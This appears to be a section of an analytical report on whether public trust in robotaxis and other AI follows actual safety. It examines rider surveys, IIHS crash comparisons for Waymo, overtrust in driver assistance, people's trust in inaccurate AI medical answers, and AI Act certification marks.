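People who have ridden in a robotaxi (a driverless taxi) are much more confident in automated vehicles than people who haven't. For *Skepticism to Advocacy* (2024), J.D. Power surveyed 773 people in Dallas, Las Vegas, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco who had ridden in a robotaxi or seen one operating in their community, along with 3,000 people nationally. Of the riders, 76% were confident about riding in a fully automated vehicle, compared with 34% of those who had only seen a robotaxi and 20% of people nationally who had never ridden in one.

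J.D. Power took these gaps as a sign that experience drives trust, but its riders, like Pew's, may already have been comfortable before they rode. Batur and Pendyala's figures allow an estimate of how strong this self-selection would have to be to produce the whole gap. In their survey, 72% of riders and 21% of non-riders were comfortable riding alone, or about 25% of adults overall.

The survey would have found the same gap even if riding had changed nobody's mind, provided that people who were already comfortable were about eight times as likely to ride as everyone else. In that case, the 7% of adults who had ridden would consist of about 5% of all adults who were already comfortable and 2% who were not. The first group would be about one in five of all comfortable adults, and the second about one in 38 of everyone else.

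An eightfold difference is large but plausible. Adults with graduate degrees were nearly six times as likely to have ridden as those with some college education or an associate degree (18.1% against 3.1%), and education presumably matters much less to whether someone rides in a driverless car than comfort with the idea does. Adults aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden as those over 65. The survey is therefore compatible with rides reassuring most passengers or none.

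The best way to tell whether riding builds trust is to ask the same people before and after a ride. The closest evidence is J.D. Power's first study of robotaxi users, in 2023, in which 47% of riders reported gaining trust during a ride. This is better than comparing riders with other people, because it compares each rider's trust with their own earlier trust. But the riders were relying on memory, and someone who enjoyed the trip may remember having been more nervous than they were. J.D. Power also described these riders as "new-tech adopters", and a ride might build either less or more trust in a nervous person who would never have booked one.

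*From Trial to Deployment* summarises a field test in South Korea that linked a good experience of an autonomous taxi to more trust and a stronger intention to use one again. This finding compares better rides with worse ones, so it does not show whether riding in itself increases trust or intention to use.

A lottery for free rides would come closer to an answer. Researchers would survey a few thousand residents, offer a random half a free trip, and survey everyone again a month later. They would have to compare everyone offered a trip, including those who declined, with everyone not offered one, because otherwise self-selection would bias the result. J.D. Power's *U.S. Robotaxi Experience Study* for 2026 has expanded its questions about the first ride and added Austin, but it still surveys people who chose to ride or happened to see the cars.

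Experience with automated cars may change some attitudes but not others. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, riders were about three times as likely as non-riders to trust AI-powered transport to be more reliable. But three in four people wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong, and three in four wanted communities to have a say in how transport uses AI. Riders and non-riders hardly differed on either point. Riders' desire for oversight gives some support for certification, even if they did not need a certificate to ride.

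### Cities that already have the cars

The same problem affects comparisons between cities. Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* describes a January 2026 survey of more than 3,000 US consumers by the Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report, a market-research project run, according to City & State, by the firm Slingshot Strategies. Among people living in Waymo's service areas, 52% thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34% elsewhere. The relative gap was larger among parents. About 30% of those inside the service areas would let their children under 18 ride in a robotaxi, compared with 12% of those outside.

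Kothari calls this "a classic case of seeing is believing". It could equally be that companies went where people already trusted the cars. A robotaxi company picks its first cities for good weather, favorable state law and plenty of well-paid people who already order rides on their phones, and only the weather is unrelated to public opinion. Marist Poll's *Self-Driving Taxis, October 2025* (2025) reported from a national survey that 56% of adults were unlikely to try a self-driving taxi if one were available to them, and that opinions varied with where people lived.

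Launches offer a way around this problem. Waymo started service in Tampa, San Diego and Denver on September 1, 2026. A researcher who had surveyed residents about robotaxis in the spring could repeat the survey next year and compare the change in answers with the change in similar cities without the service. The January survey can't be used for this because a national sample of 3,000 would include only about 30 people from the Denver area, and the comparison would need several hundred in each city.

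People who live among self-driving cars also disagree about them. San Francisco has had more of the cars for longer than almost any other American city. In Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*, 54% of self-described moderate voters considered self-driving cars a good thing and 10% viewed them negatively. Among progressives, 25% were in favour and 30% against. Both groups see much the same cars, so something other than exposure must explain the gap. One consultant quoted in the article suggests worry about jobs and mistrust of large companies, neither of which a safety certificate would address.

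Some opponents have also acted on their opinions, putting traffic cones on the cars' hoods in San Francisco to immobilise them. People who do not want to ride can choose not to order a car, but they still have to share the road with it. Only 22% of the adults in Batur and Pendyala's survey would feel comfortable walking or cycling near an automated vehicle, slightly fewer than would feel comfortable riding alone in one. Studies of bookings miss people who share the road with these cars but do not ride in them.

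### Privacy, harassment and price

Much of the appeal of driverless cars is that there is no driver. In the Los Angeles survey, 23% rated driverless vehicles safe or very safe from harassment or crime, compared with 17% for Uber and Lyft. Among women, the figures were 21% and 13%. Only 9% rated driverless vehicles safe from crashes, the lowest score for any form of transport in the survey. J.D. Power found in 2024 that 77% of riders would prefer a robotaxi to an ordinary ride-hailing service at the same price if they needed to have a private conversation, but that riders preferred a human driver in unfamiliar areas.

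So a person can think the car is more likely to crash and still choose it because they are less likely to be harassed. Women seem to differ in how they weigh these risks. In the January survey, 56% of women in Waymo's areas worried more about the safety of the technology than about harassment or assault by a human driver, as did 69% of women elsewhere. A large minority of women in Waymo's areas might therefore ride to avoid harassment, which a certificate about driving does not cover. Yet men were more than twice as likely as women to have ridden in Batur and Pendyala's survey, at 10.2% against 4.1%.

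Trust also depends on what the car is carrying, even when the vehicle and its safety record are the same. In J.D. Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026), 54% of vehicle owners reported high trust in a fully automated vehicle for picking up food, and 31% for transporting children.

Price may matter more than any of this. The clearest evidence comes from Wuhan, where the Chinese company Baidu runs driverless Apollo taxis. The service operates in several Chinese cities and had a fleet of nearly 1,000 vehicles. It entered the market with subsidised fares, roughly a third of what ordinary taxis charge. The survey in *From Trial to Deployment* drew 336 usable responses, some of them from people at more than 40 of the service's pick-up points. About 60% of respondents had ridden in one of the cars, two-thirds considered the taxis safe, 80% were willing to try one, and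 59% planned to use them regularly.

Only 36% of respondents agreed that they would keep riding often if fares matched or slightly exceeded those of ordinary taxis, while 34% disagreed. Many people who call the taxis safe evidently ride them because fares are low. About 77% thought current law and oversight insufficient, yet were riding or planning to ride anyway. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that people need to trust the regulator before they will ride.

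The survey also asked people to rank four ways of making each of ten real journeys in the evening rush hour, with times and fares from the companies' own apps. For one 4.7-kilometre trip, the robotaxi cost 10.42 yuan and took 19 minutes, an ordinary taxi cost 12 yuan and took 18 minutes, and public transport cost 2 yuan and took 34 minutes. About half of the respondents put the robotaxi first for at least five of the ten journeys. These choices were hypothetical, but they involved a service people could see outside and prices they might really pay. The sample leaned heavily towards the service's likely customers, since more than 80% were in their twenties and thirties and many were standing at its pick-up points.

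The researchers' figures do not support their conclusion that sensitivity to cost was the strongest influence on how often people chose the robotaxi. Their statistical model estimates the effect at 0.79 with a standard error of 5.79, so the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between about −11 and 12. The model's negative estimate for trust is also weak evidence. People's direct answers about fares are better evidence than the model that price matters.

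### The robotaxi that is "100 percent safe"

A March 2026 poll came closest to testing what perfect reassurance would do. The Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report asked 2,081 US consumers whether they would ride in a robotaxi. Hawkins reports in *Most people still don't want anything to do with robotaxis* that 53% said no and another 26% were not currently considering it. CoMotion's *Robotaxis' public opinion problem* describes the 53% as people who would never ride.

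The pollsters then told people to assume that the technology was "100 percent safe". On that assumption, 42% would still never consider a robotaxi and 22% were not currently considering one. The share who gave neither answer rose from 21% to 36%. About four in five of the people who had ruled out riding still ruled it out.

Next they asked respondents to choose between the perfectly safe robotaxi and a taxi with a human driver. The robotaxi was chosen by 12% and the human driver by 56%. When the robotaxi was $5 cheaper, 19% chose it and 48% chose the human driver. About a third picked neither each time, which fits the poll's finding that a third or more of respondents consistently said they did not use taxis or ride-hailing and had no plans to. Among people who picked one, the robotaxi's share rose from about 18% to 28% with the discount.

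No certificate can guarantee more than perfect safety, so a real one should usually raise willingness to ride by less than this assumption did. If only 20 people in 100 noticed a certificate and believed its issuer, as in the invented example in the first section, a gain of 15 points would shrink to 3. The people who were still unwilling have some other objection. About a third of respondents said no amount of money would get them into a robotaxi, and 32% would prefer a human driver even if the robotaxi were both safe and cheaper. A safety certificate would not address the objections of people who like talking to the driver or think the driver should keep the job.

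The 15 points are not a strict upper limit, however. People who do not believe that any car can be 100 percent safe won't change their minds because a pollster asks them to assume it, so some may have answered as though someone had only claimed the car was safe. A modest claim from a body they trust could persuade a few of them more than an unattributed claim of perfect safety. Respondents had also ruled out robotaxis just before the pollsters asked them to assume perfect safety, and some may have kept their answer to be consistent. A cleaner test would ask one random group about an ordinary robotaxi and another about a perfectly safe one.

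The same poll has an apparently much stronger result in the other direction. After seeing figures on the crashes of Tesla's robotaxis compared with Waymo's, 69% of respondents said they were less likely to consider riding in a Tesla robotaxi. But only 21% had been open to riding in any robotaxi before seeing the figures, so at least 48% of the sample said they were less likely to do something they already didn't intend to do. Their answers show that they disapprove of Tesla's record, but they don't show that many people changed their plans.

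Waymo can fill its cars without persuading most people. If 12% of consumers prefer a robotaxi at the same price, that is far more than the 5% in the poll who said they would use one right now. A certificate that persuaded a few hesitant people in Los Angeles to ride might add a good deal to a company's revenue but barely change a national poll of trust. For a government that hopes to make the general public comfortable with the technology, the 42% for whom perfect safety was not enough matter more.

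### Stars on the window sticker

Crash-test ratings for ordinary cars are probably the closest everyday equivalent to a safety certificate that people see when making a choice. NHTSA crashes selected new models and awards them one to five stars, and since 2007 US law has required a new car's window sticker to show the stars or state that the government has not rated the model. The agency chooses which models to test, so a missing rating does not mean the maker avoided the test, as a missing label in a voluntary scheme might. A rating also reports the result of a physical test, unlike many certificates for automated vehicles.

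Sales figures can be a very misleading measure of whether buyers care about safety ratings. A carmaker usually improves crash protection when it redesigns a model, and the redesigned model also has a new body, new features and a new advertising campaign. If it sells better, the higher safety rating may not be the reason. Good ratings are also so common that they often do little to distinguish one car from another.

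NHTSA's star ratings allow a better comparison. The agency calculates injury risk from crash-dummy measurements and converts ranges of risk into stars, so two cars with almost the same measurements can end up a star apart if they fall on either side of a cut-off. Because the two cars are about equally safe, any consistent difference in how sales of such cars change once the ratings come out would be an effect of the label rather than of the cars' safety. The same method would work for any certificate with a numerical pass mark, provided that the issuer kept the scores of products that narrowly failed.

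Even a large effect of the stars would not apply directly to driverless taxis. Someone in a showroom has usually decided to buy a car, and the stars help them choose among several that a human will drive. Labels on AI products also seemed to work best when people could compare them. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and an Uber has to compare a machine with a person, and there is no common star rating for the two. The Uber app shows earlier passengers' ratings of the driver, but these mostly reflect how pleasant the trips were.

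## Whether trust follows actual safety

Driverless taxis and human drivers can be compared by their crash rates, though no star rating covers both. If the public's trust matched actual safety, it would follow those rates. Waymo is the only driverless company that has published data on enough miles to check whether it does.

### Waymo and human drivers in the same cities

The best outside estimate of Waymo's safety comes from IIHS, which insurers fund. Its July 2026 study, *Rise of the machines*, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in Phoenix, Los Angeles, San Francisco and Austin, where Waymo drove about 50 million miles with nobody at the wheel and people drove about 222 billion. For crashes that a person would normally report to the police, Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives rates of 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

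| Crashes per mile | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 68% fewer |
| Crashes that injured someone | 81% fewer |
| Crashes with no other vehicle | 85% fewer |
| Running into the back of another vehicle | 91% fewer |
| Being hit from behind | 40% fewer |
| All crashes, Phoenix | 76% fewer |
| All crashes, Los Angeles | 71% fewer |
| All crashes, San Francisco | 35% fewer |
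| All crashes, Austin | 4% more |

Waymo's cars were hit from behind less often than human drivers' cars, although one might expect a cautious car that brakes readily to be hit more often. The city figures are less certain because the whole comparison rests on 64 Waymo crashes. Waymo began a limited service in Austin only in 2024, and the 4% excess there could easily be chance. The smaller advantage in San Francisco is harder to dismiss as chance, so people there have less reason for confidence than people in Phoenix.

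People and companies report very different things, which made the comparison difficult. Human drivers generally have to tell the police only about crashes that injure someone or cause more than about $1,000 of damage, and many keep quiet even then to protect their insurance premiums. IIHS puts the share of crashes that go unreported at about half, and at a third for injury crashes. Robotaxi companies had to tell NHTSA about far smaller incidents. Eric Teoh, who led the study, and colleagues therefore cut the federal reports down in steps:

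1. They started with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024.
2. They removed duplicates and incidents in which the automation was off, the vehicle was not on a public road, or no real crash took place. This left 736 crashes.
3. They judged from each report whether a reasonable person would have told the police. A crash that set off an airbag always counted. A crash after which someone complained of pain but left the scene did not.
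4. They kept the 22% that passed. For the crash rate, they used only the 64 in which a Waymo had no human driver.

The third step depends on judgement, so critics can fairly ask how much that judgement affects the result. Hughes's main complaint in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* (2026) was that the data are difficult to sort. But at the human rate, 50 million miles would produce about 203 reportable crashes, and the researchers counted 64 for Waymo. They would need to have wrongly excluded about 139 Waymo crashes, more than twice as many as they kept, to erase its advantage. Chance could not erase it either, since 64 crashes are consistent with a true reduction of about 60% to 76%.

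In September 2026, Waymo reported that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 271 million miles, or 841 fewer crashes, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). That is close to the IIHS figure of 81%, but the two estimates are not independent because both use Waymo's mileage and the crash reports Waymo files. Their agreement suggests that Waymo did not skew the analysis, but it is weaker evidence that the underlying data are accurate.

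### What the comparison leaves out

Six months before the IIHS study, *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) collected objections from independent researchers. Many of these objections also apply to the IIHS result.

The most serious objection concerns deaths. Waymo's cars had by then driven about 127 million miles and been in two fatal crashes, though Waymo was not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that this is one fatal crash per 64 million miles, while Americans drive around 80 million miles for each traffic death.

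This comparison is weaker than it looks because it rests on only two fatal crashes. At the human rate, 127 million miles would produce about 1.6 deaths, so there would be a nearly even chance of two or more deaths if Waymo drove as well as people do. If Waymo's cars were twice as safe, the chance would still be about one in five. The comparison is also unfair to Waymo, because the national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles crash. One of the two crashes was a seven-car collision in San Francisco, and if the owners of all seven cars counted that death against their own mileage, it would be counted seven times.

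Raifman agreed that Waymo had not driven enough to settle the matter. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated that a clear comparison would take around 2 billion miles, about seven times Waymo's total in September 2026. Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research, conceded that Waymo had driven too few miles to draw conclusions about fatal crashes alone. Waymo instead combines deaths with serious injuries, and Victor claimed a more than tenfold reduction in that category. Zipper objected that records of serious injuries are more likely to be incomplete than records of deaths.

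Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's transport-technology centre, objected that Waymo's cars had mostly driven on city streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less, while people also drive on highways. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Waymo's researchers, addresses part of this objection by matching the human figures to the same road types, vehicle types and places. That makes the comparison fair for those roads, but it doesn't show how the cars perform on freeways, where California found an "imminent hazard" in November.

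Koopman also noted that robotaxis carry fewer people who could get hurt. A robotaxi that is empty half the time and carries one passenger the other half averages 0.5 occupants. An ordinary taxi with the same customers averages 1.5, because it always has a driver. Koopman would therefore expect a robotaxi to do only a third as much harm to occupants, even if it drove no better.

Emptier cars could explain some of the 81% reduction in injury crashes, but not all of it. Even if every injury were to someone inside the taxi, lower occupancy would cut injury crashes by about two-thirds at most, and Waymo would still have about 43% fewer injury crashes than its occupancy predicts. Occupancy explains much less of the 68% figure, because a crash can be reportable without hurting anyone.

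Remote staff help Waymo's cars when they get stuck, and Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argues that a safety claim is incomplete without information on how much they do. Waymo replied that the testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its remote assistance and found that it met industry standards for best practice. That doesn't answer Cummings's objection, because a programme can meet those standards without anyone outside knowing how many staff watch how many cars. The journalist Junko Yoshida says this is still unknown.

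Waymo also updates its software often, so its past record describes older versions. Koopman proposes that companies "reset the odometer" after a major update. Taken literally, this would prevent any company from showing that its cars are safer, because it would replace each version long before that version had driven enough miles. Waymo says it tests every major update on roads and in simulation. A compromise would be to keep the whole record but also publish the crash rate for each version, so that people could spot a sudden rise.

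Joseph Young, a spokesperson for IIHS, told Zipper that there was not enough data on Tesla's or Zoox's robotaxis to draw conclusions. A poll question about "driverless cars" therefore covers one company with good evidence of safety and several with almost none.

Safer cars could also lead to more crashes if people travel more. In Zipper's example, cars are 20% safer but increase driving by 30%, which raises crashes by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). With the 68% reduction in crashes that IIHS found, driving would have to more than triple before total crashes rose, so the objection is much weaker against a safety advantage that large.

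Waymo's cars probably crash and injure people much less often than human drivers on the city streets where they operate, but it is still unknown whether they kill fewer people.

### How trust has moved since 2018

J.D. Power's Mobility Confidence Index, compiled with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, measures how comfortable people are with fully automated vehicles on a scale of 0 to 100. The latest survey covered 2,898 vehicle owners. AAA polls drivers every year on whether they are afraid of riding in a self-driving car. In *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*, James reports a Gallup poll on what mix of human drivers and driverless cars people think would make roads safest.

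| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| J.D. Power's index | 37 (2023), 39 (2024) | 39 (April 2026) |
| Drivers afraid to ride (AAA) | 55% (2022), 68% (2023), 66% (2024) | 61% (January 2025) |
| Roads safest with all or mostly driverless cars (Gallup) | 28% (2018) | 19% (October 2025) |
| Roads safest with all or mostly human drivers (Gallup) | 47% (2018) | 58% (October 2025) |

None of these measures shows confidence growing in step with Waymo's record. J.D. Power's index rose only two points while driverless taxis went from a novelty to a regular service in several large cities. KQAK's *AAA* reports that the share who would trust a self-driving car rose from 9% to 13% between 2024 and 2025. AAA's figure for the share who are afraid has fallen since 2023 but was still higher in 2025 than in 2022.

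In 2018, 19% of Gallup's respondents expected driverless cars to be in common use within five years, and by 2025, 31% did. So people noticed that the technology was advancing but became less convinced that it would make roads safer. The share who would own or lease such a car stayed at 19%.

*Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026), from the AAA Foundation, a research charity linked to AAA, found a trend in the same direction. It uses a random-sample survey and covers licensed drivers who knew at least a little about vehicle automation. Over the six years, these drivers became less comfortable with fully automated robotaxis and private cars, and more comfortable with fully automated subways and trains. A general fear of machines would not produce that difference. People may think a train on a track is easier to automate, or they may have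 ridden driverless trains at airports for years.

Differences in trust between places do not follow the crash figures either. In Los Angeles, where Waymo had 71% fewer crashes than human drivers, only 9% of county residents rated driverless vehicles safe from crashes. In Texas, FOX 4 reported that people in Austin were the most likely to consider automated vehicles safe, yet Austin is the one city where IIHS found no advantage over human drivers. The cities differ in too many other ways for this to prove anything. Austin residents may know the cars better, for example, and they see Tesla's robotaxis as well as Waymo's.

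Some opposition would remain even if people knew the crash figures. KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* describes an analysis of answers from 4,631 US adults. Around 85% expected driverless cars to eliminate jobs, and more than 62% would not want to ride in one. People who knew more about the cars were more willing to ride in them but also more likely to expect harm to jobs and equality. Measures of comfort and willingness to ride reflect these worries as well as doubts about safety, so they would not follow crash rates exactly even among well-informed people.

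Broderick (2026), in *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*, reported in October that Americans may be warming to the cars. J.D. Power's April survey would have been too early to show this change.

### Too much trust in driver assistance

By contrast, the AAA Foundation found that drivers' trust in Level 2 driver-assistance systems rose between 2019 and 2025. Drivers also came to prefer these systems, see them as safer and worry about them less.

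Rising trust can be reasonable if people trust a system to help and still watch it closely, but they watch it badly. According to IIHS, the monotony of supervising tires drivers' attention, and many drivers trust the technology too much. In 2022 the institute surveyed about 600 regular users of three driver-assistance systems, all of which required supervision, and asked whether they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. The share who said they were was 53% for General Motors' Super Cruise, 42% for Tesla's Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist.

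When NHTSA closed an investigation of Autopilot in 2024, it had analysed 467 crashes in detail. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid, or at least to hit less hard. These cases show that drivers were often not supervising when they needed to, but they cannot show how often Autopilot prevents crashes, because nobody files a report when a crash is avoided.

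There is also no good evidence that driver assistance makes driving safer overall. IIHS and its sister institute studied Nissan and BMW cars in 2024 and found little sign that partial automation prevents crashes beyond those that simpler features, such as automatic emergency braking, already prevent. So Americans have come to trust driver assistance more even though it has no clear safety benefit, while growing more wary of self-driving cars, whose leading operator has a large one.

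Product names probably contribute. In 2019 IIHS published a survey that gave about 2,000 drivers the names of five driver-assistance systems without saying who made them. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. They had little except the name to go on, although some will have recognised Tesla's brand and remembered its publicity. A name like this works as informal self-certification, because buyers take it as the maker's statement of what the car can do.

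But names cannot be the whole cause of overtrust. Among actual users in 2022, Super Cruise produced more overtrust than Autopilot, even though its name suggests less capability. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways, which may encourage them to pay less attention to the road.

The public seems to understand the problem in general terms. hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream* reports that 81% of respondents in a 2026 US poll agreed with a court ruling that the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving may mislead. The 81% is probably too high, because people are more likely to agree with a statement when told that a court has ruled that way. In the same poll, 63% thought that drivers using Full Self-Driving paid too little attention to the road. These respondents were mostly judging other people, and a driver who thinks others are careless can still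 feel safe looking at a phone.

People in the industry also blame advertising. China Daily's *Survey reveals smart mobility trust gap* (2026) reports on an international survey of 1,022 mobility professionals. Two-thirds said that some carmakers' advertising overstates what driver assistance can do, and 30% named misunderstanding or misuse of it as the leading cause of road-safety problems. The brake maker Brembo supported the research. The 30% figure reflects opinions rather than crash counts, and speeding and alcohol surely still kill far more people than misunderstanding or misuse of driver assistance.

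### How much safer the public wants the cars to be

People who know the crash figures may still want self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers. In *How safe is safe enough for self-driving vehicles?* (2019), Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu asked 499 people whether a given level of traffic risk was acceptable, for either self-driving or human-driven vehicles. They then compared the risk levels that the same share of people would accept for each kind, and found that self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe to be equally tolerated. About half of the respondents hoped for a risk a hundred times lower than today's.

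According to IIHS figures, Waymo's cars are about three times as safe as human drivers for reportable crashes and about five times as safe for injury crashes. On this evidence, they are nearly safe enough for people to tolerate them as readily as ordinary cars. The comparison is rough, because deaths probably matter most to people and Waymo's death rate is unknown.

People accept driverless cars far less than ordinary cars, and a demanding safety standard is only part of the reason. In a May 2026 YouGov poll, 65% of adults thought that riding in a driverless car was less safe than riding with an average driver. Most people who distrust the cars therefore think they are worse than human drivers, rather than holding them to a strict standard that Waymo's known record narrowly fails to meet.

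Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan identified two of the psychological causes in *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), which reports three preregistered studies with 4,566 people. One is algorithm aversion, a tendency to prefer human judgement to a machine's even when the machine does better. The other is that most people think they drive better than average. Someone who believes they are 50% safer than the average driver would see a car that is only 20% safer as worse than their own driving. Shariff and colleagues found these attitudes hard to change and suggested that advocates may be wrong to emphasise safety so much.

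Some drivers may be right to think they are much safer than average, at least when sober, experienced and on a familiar road, because the average includes drunk, exhausted and very young drivers. About three in ten US road deaths involve a drunk driver. But someone choosing between a Waymo and an Uber won't be driving either way, so their own skill should not matter to the choice. In the March 2026 poll, 42% of people would still never consider a robotaxi even when told to assume it was "100 percent safe", which suggests that safety is not the whole issue.

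Officials are getting impatient with the higher standard for automated vehicles. After the IIHS study, Jonathan Adkins of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road-safety offices, complained that people had expected the vehicles "to be flawless while quietly accepting" what human drivers do, according to GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*. But Adkins understates the case for a higher standard. A bad driver endangers the people nearby, while a faulty update can put the same mistake into thousands of cars overnight. People who share the road with test vehicles also bear a risk they did not choose. These reasons justify a margin of safety, but they do not seem to justify a demand for perfection.

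### When it is reasonable not to trust

Most people will never read a crash study, and doing so would hardly be worth their time. If a ride is five miles long and the IIHS rates apply, choosing a Waymo over a human driver avoids one reportable crash in about 72,000 rides. A person who takes a taxi twice a month would avoid one such crash every 3,000 years on average, so someone who prefers a human driver gives up very little safety. Across a city, however, these choices and the votes that follow from them add up to real injuries.

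The information people get without effort is also misleading, and it can lead them to trust automated vehicles too little or too much. Non-riders hear about driverless cars mostly from the news, which reports crashes and not the millions of miles in between. Drivers who use driver assistance mostly see it work. At 4.06 reportable crashes per million miles, about 5 in 100 people who drive 13,000 miles in a year will have one. If a badly supervised system doubled the risk, about 10 in 100 would. The other 90 would have no reportable crash that year, and would probably see that as a reason to trust the system more.

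A cautious layperson could reasonably withhold trust from driverless cars as a category, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, Waymo's software changes over time, and a visitor to a new city may not know which company's car will turn up. They would have less reason to be confident that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers, since nothing in the public record supports that for Waymo. "Not sure" would be a better answer for someone who has not looked into it. Pollsters who want to measure whether trust matches safety should offer that answer and name the company.

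The IIHS study could test whether an independent judgement can reach people who do not read studies. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* called the result a key milestone for earning public trust. YouGov asked its question two months before the study came out, so asking it again now would show whether the 65% has changed. But the freeway trouble in November would make any change hard to interpret, and most people have probably not heard of the study.

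### Medical answers, right and wrong

Researchers can control how accurate a medical AI is in an experiment, but they can't control crashes on public roads. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions that people had asked doctors on HealthTap, an online health service, and had the language model GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians rated 56% of the AI's answers accurate and the rest inaccurate. The researchers then showed online participants 30 accurate AI answers, 30 inaccurate ones and 30 from doctors, mixed together.

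In the first of three experiments, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than tossing a coin, yet felt quite confident. In the second, 96 people rated the answers without knowing who had written them:

| | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
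| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfying (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

People trusted the inaccurate answers nearly as much as the accurate ones, with a gap of 0.20 on a five-point scale. They said they would follow the advice about equally often in all three cases. Accurate answers scored slightly higher on every measure, so trust may follow accuracy a little, but far too weakly to protect people from bad advice.

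The comparison with doctors, however, is less damning than it appears. DHInsights' *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025) reported that people preferred the AI's answers even when they were wrong, but the difference between inaccurate AI answers and doctors' answers was not statistically significant. The doctors' answers were also an imperfect benchmark, since they were hurried forum posts, some full of typing errors, that participants found harder to understand. Six other physicians who rated the answers without knowing the source saw no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's answers overall and the doctors'.

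The participants were also imagining someone else's illness, and they read a single answer without being able to ask follow-up questions. Current models answer medical questions much more accurately than GPT-3, so blind trust in them would mislead people less often. That accuracy would not make people better at noticing the remaining mistakes. If anything, a patient who has had many good answers will be less likely to check the next one.

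In the third experiment, the researchers told each of 100 participants that all the answers came from a doctor, from an AI, or from a doctor assisted by AI. These labels mostly had little effect. Participants trusted accurate AI answers more when they believed a doctor had written them, but the doctor label did not clearly increase trust in inaccurate ones (p = 0.49). If this result held up, it would be reassuring, because it would mean that crediting a bad answer to a respected source does not make people trust it more. But only about 33 people were given each label, which is too few to rely on.

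Physicians also judged answers by their source. Three who knew which answers came from the AI rated those answers as less accurate, weaker and less complete than the doctors' answers, while six who did not know rated the two about the same. The two groups were different physicians, so part of the gap may reflect differences between the individuals. Still, hospitals that count on doctors to catch an AI's mistakes should expect some of them to reject its good advice as well.

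Patients nonetheless rely on doctors when deciding whether to trust AI. DHInsights describes a 2023 study in which 52% of respondents preferred a human doctor for diagnosis and treatment, but many more accepted AI if their primary-care physician endorsed it. The severity of the disease did not significantly affect their trust.

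## What the evidence implies for AI trust marks

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online guide to the EU's AI law, says that the law "ensures that Europeans can trust what AI has to offer". AI systems that the law classes as high-risk will carry a CE mark as a visible sign of that promise. How much the mark helps people depends on what it certifies and whether they ever see it.

### Marks for AI in late 2026

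The range of schemes includes the CE mark, certificates for the management standard ISO/IEC 42001, the Swiss Digital Trust Label that Scharowski and colleagues tested, and Trustworthy AI, a seal from the Austrian research company Know Center.

| Mark | Issuer | What it attests | Where the public might see it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE mark under the AI Act | The maker, sometimes with a notified body | That the system and the maker's procedures meet the law | On the product, in its interface or in its documents | No fixed term, but notified bodies' certificates last up to four or five years |
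| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Private certification bodies | That an organisation manages its AI in a set way | In company announcements and certifiers' online registers | Three years |
| Digital Trust Label | Swiss Digital Initiative | Mostly a company's handling of data and running of a service | On the service | Three years |
| Trustworthy AI | Know Center | That a tool, service, system or model meets seven criteria | On the product, with an identification number | Two years |

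None of these marks shows how often the AI is wrong.

The CE mark is likely to become the most common of the four, but not soon. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as software that sorts job applications, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legislators postponed the rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated this October) reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have since published one standard, on quality management. Until the new rules start, a CE mark on medical software does not show compliance with the AI Act. Cars will not need the AI Act's mark, because the EU regulates them through type approval.

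In many cases, the maker will award the CE mark to itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, companies that make AI for hiring, education or credit scoring assess their own systems without a notified body (an independent assessor). A notified body must assess most medical software, as well as biometric systems such as face recognition unless the maker has followed official standards. An applicant who trusts a hiring tool because of its CE mark will therefore be relying on the maker's own assessment.

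That applicant probably won't see the mark anyway. The European Commission's *Article 48* lets the maker of a digital product place the mark in the program's interface, which only the employer opens. Most stand-alone high-risk systems must also be listed in an EU database, but systems for policing, migration and border control go into a section closed to the public, as the marked-up law in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. An applicant could look up the hiring tool there, but only after finding out its name.

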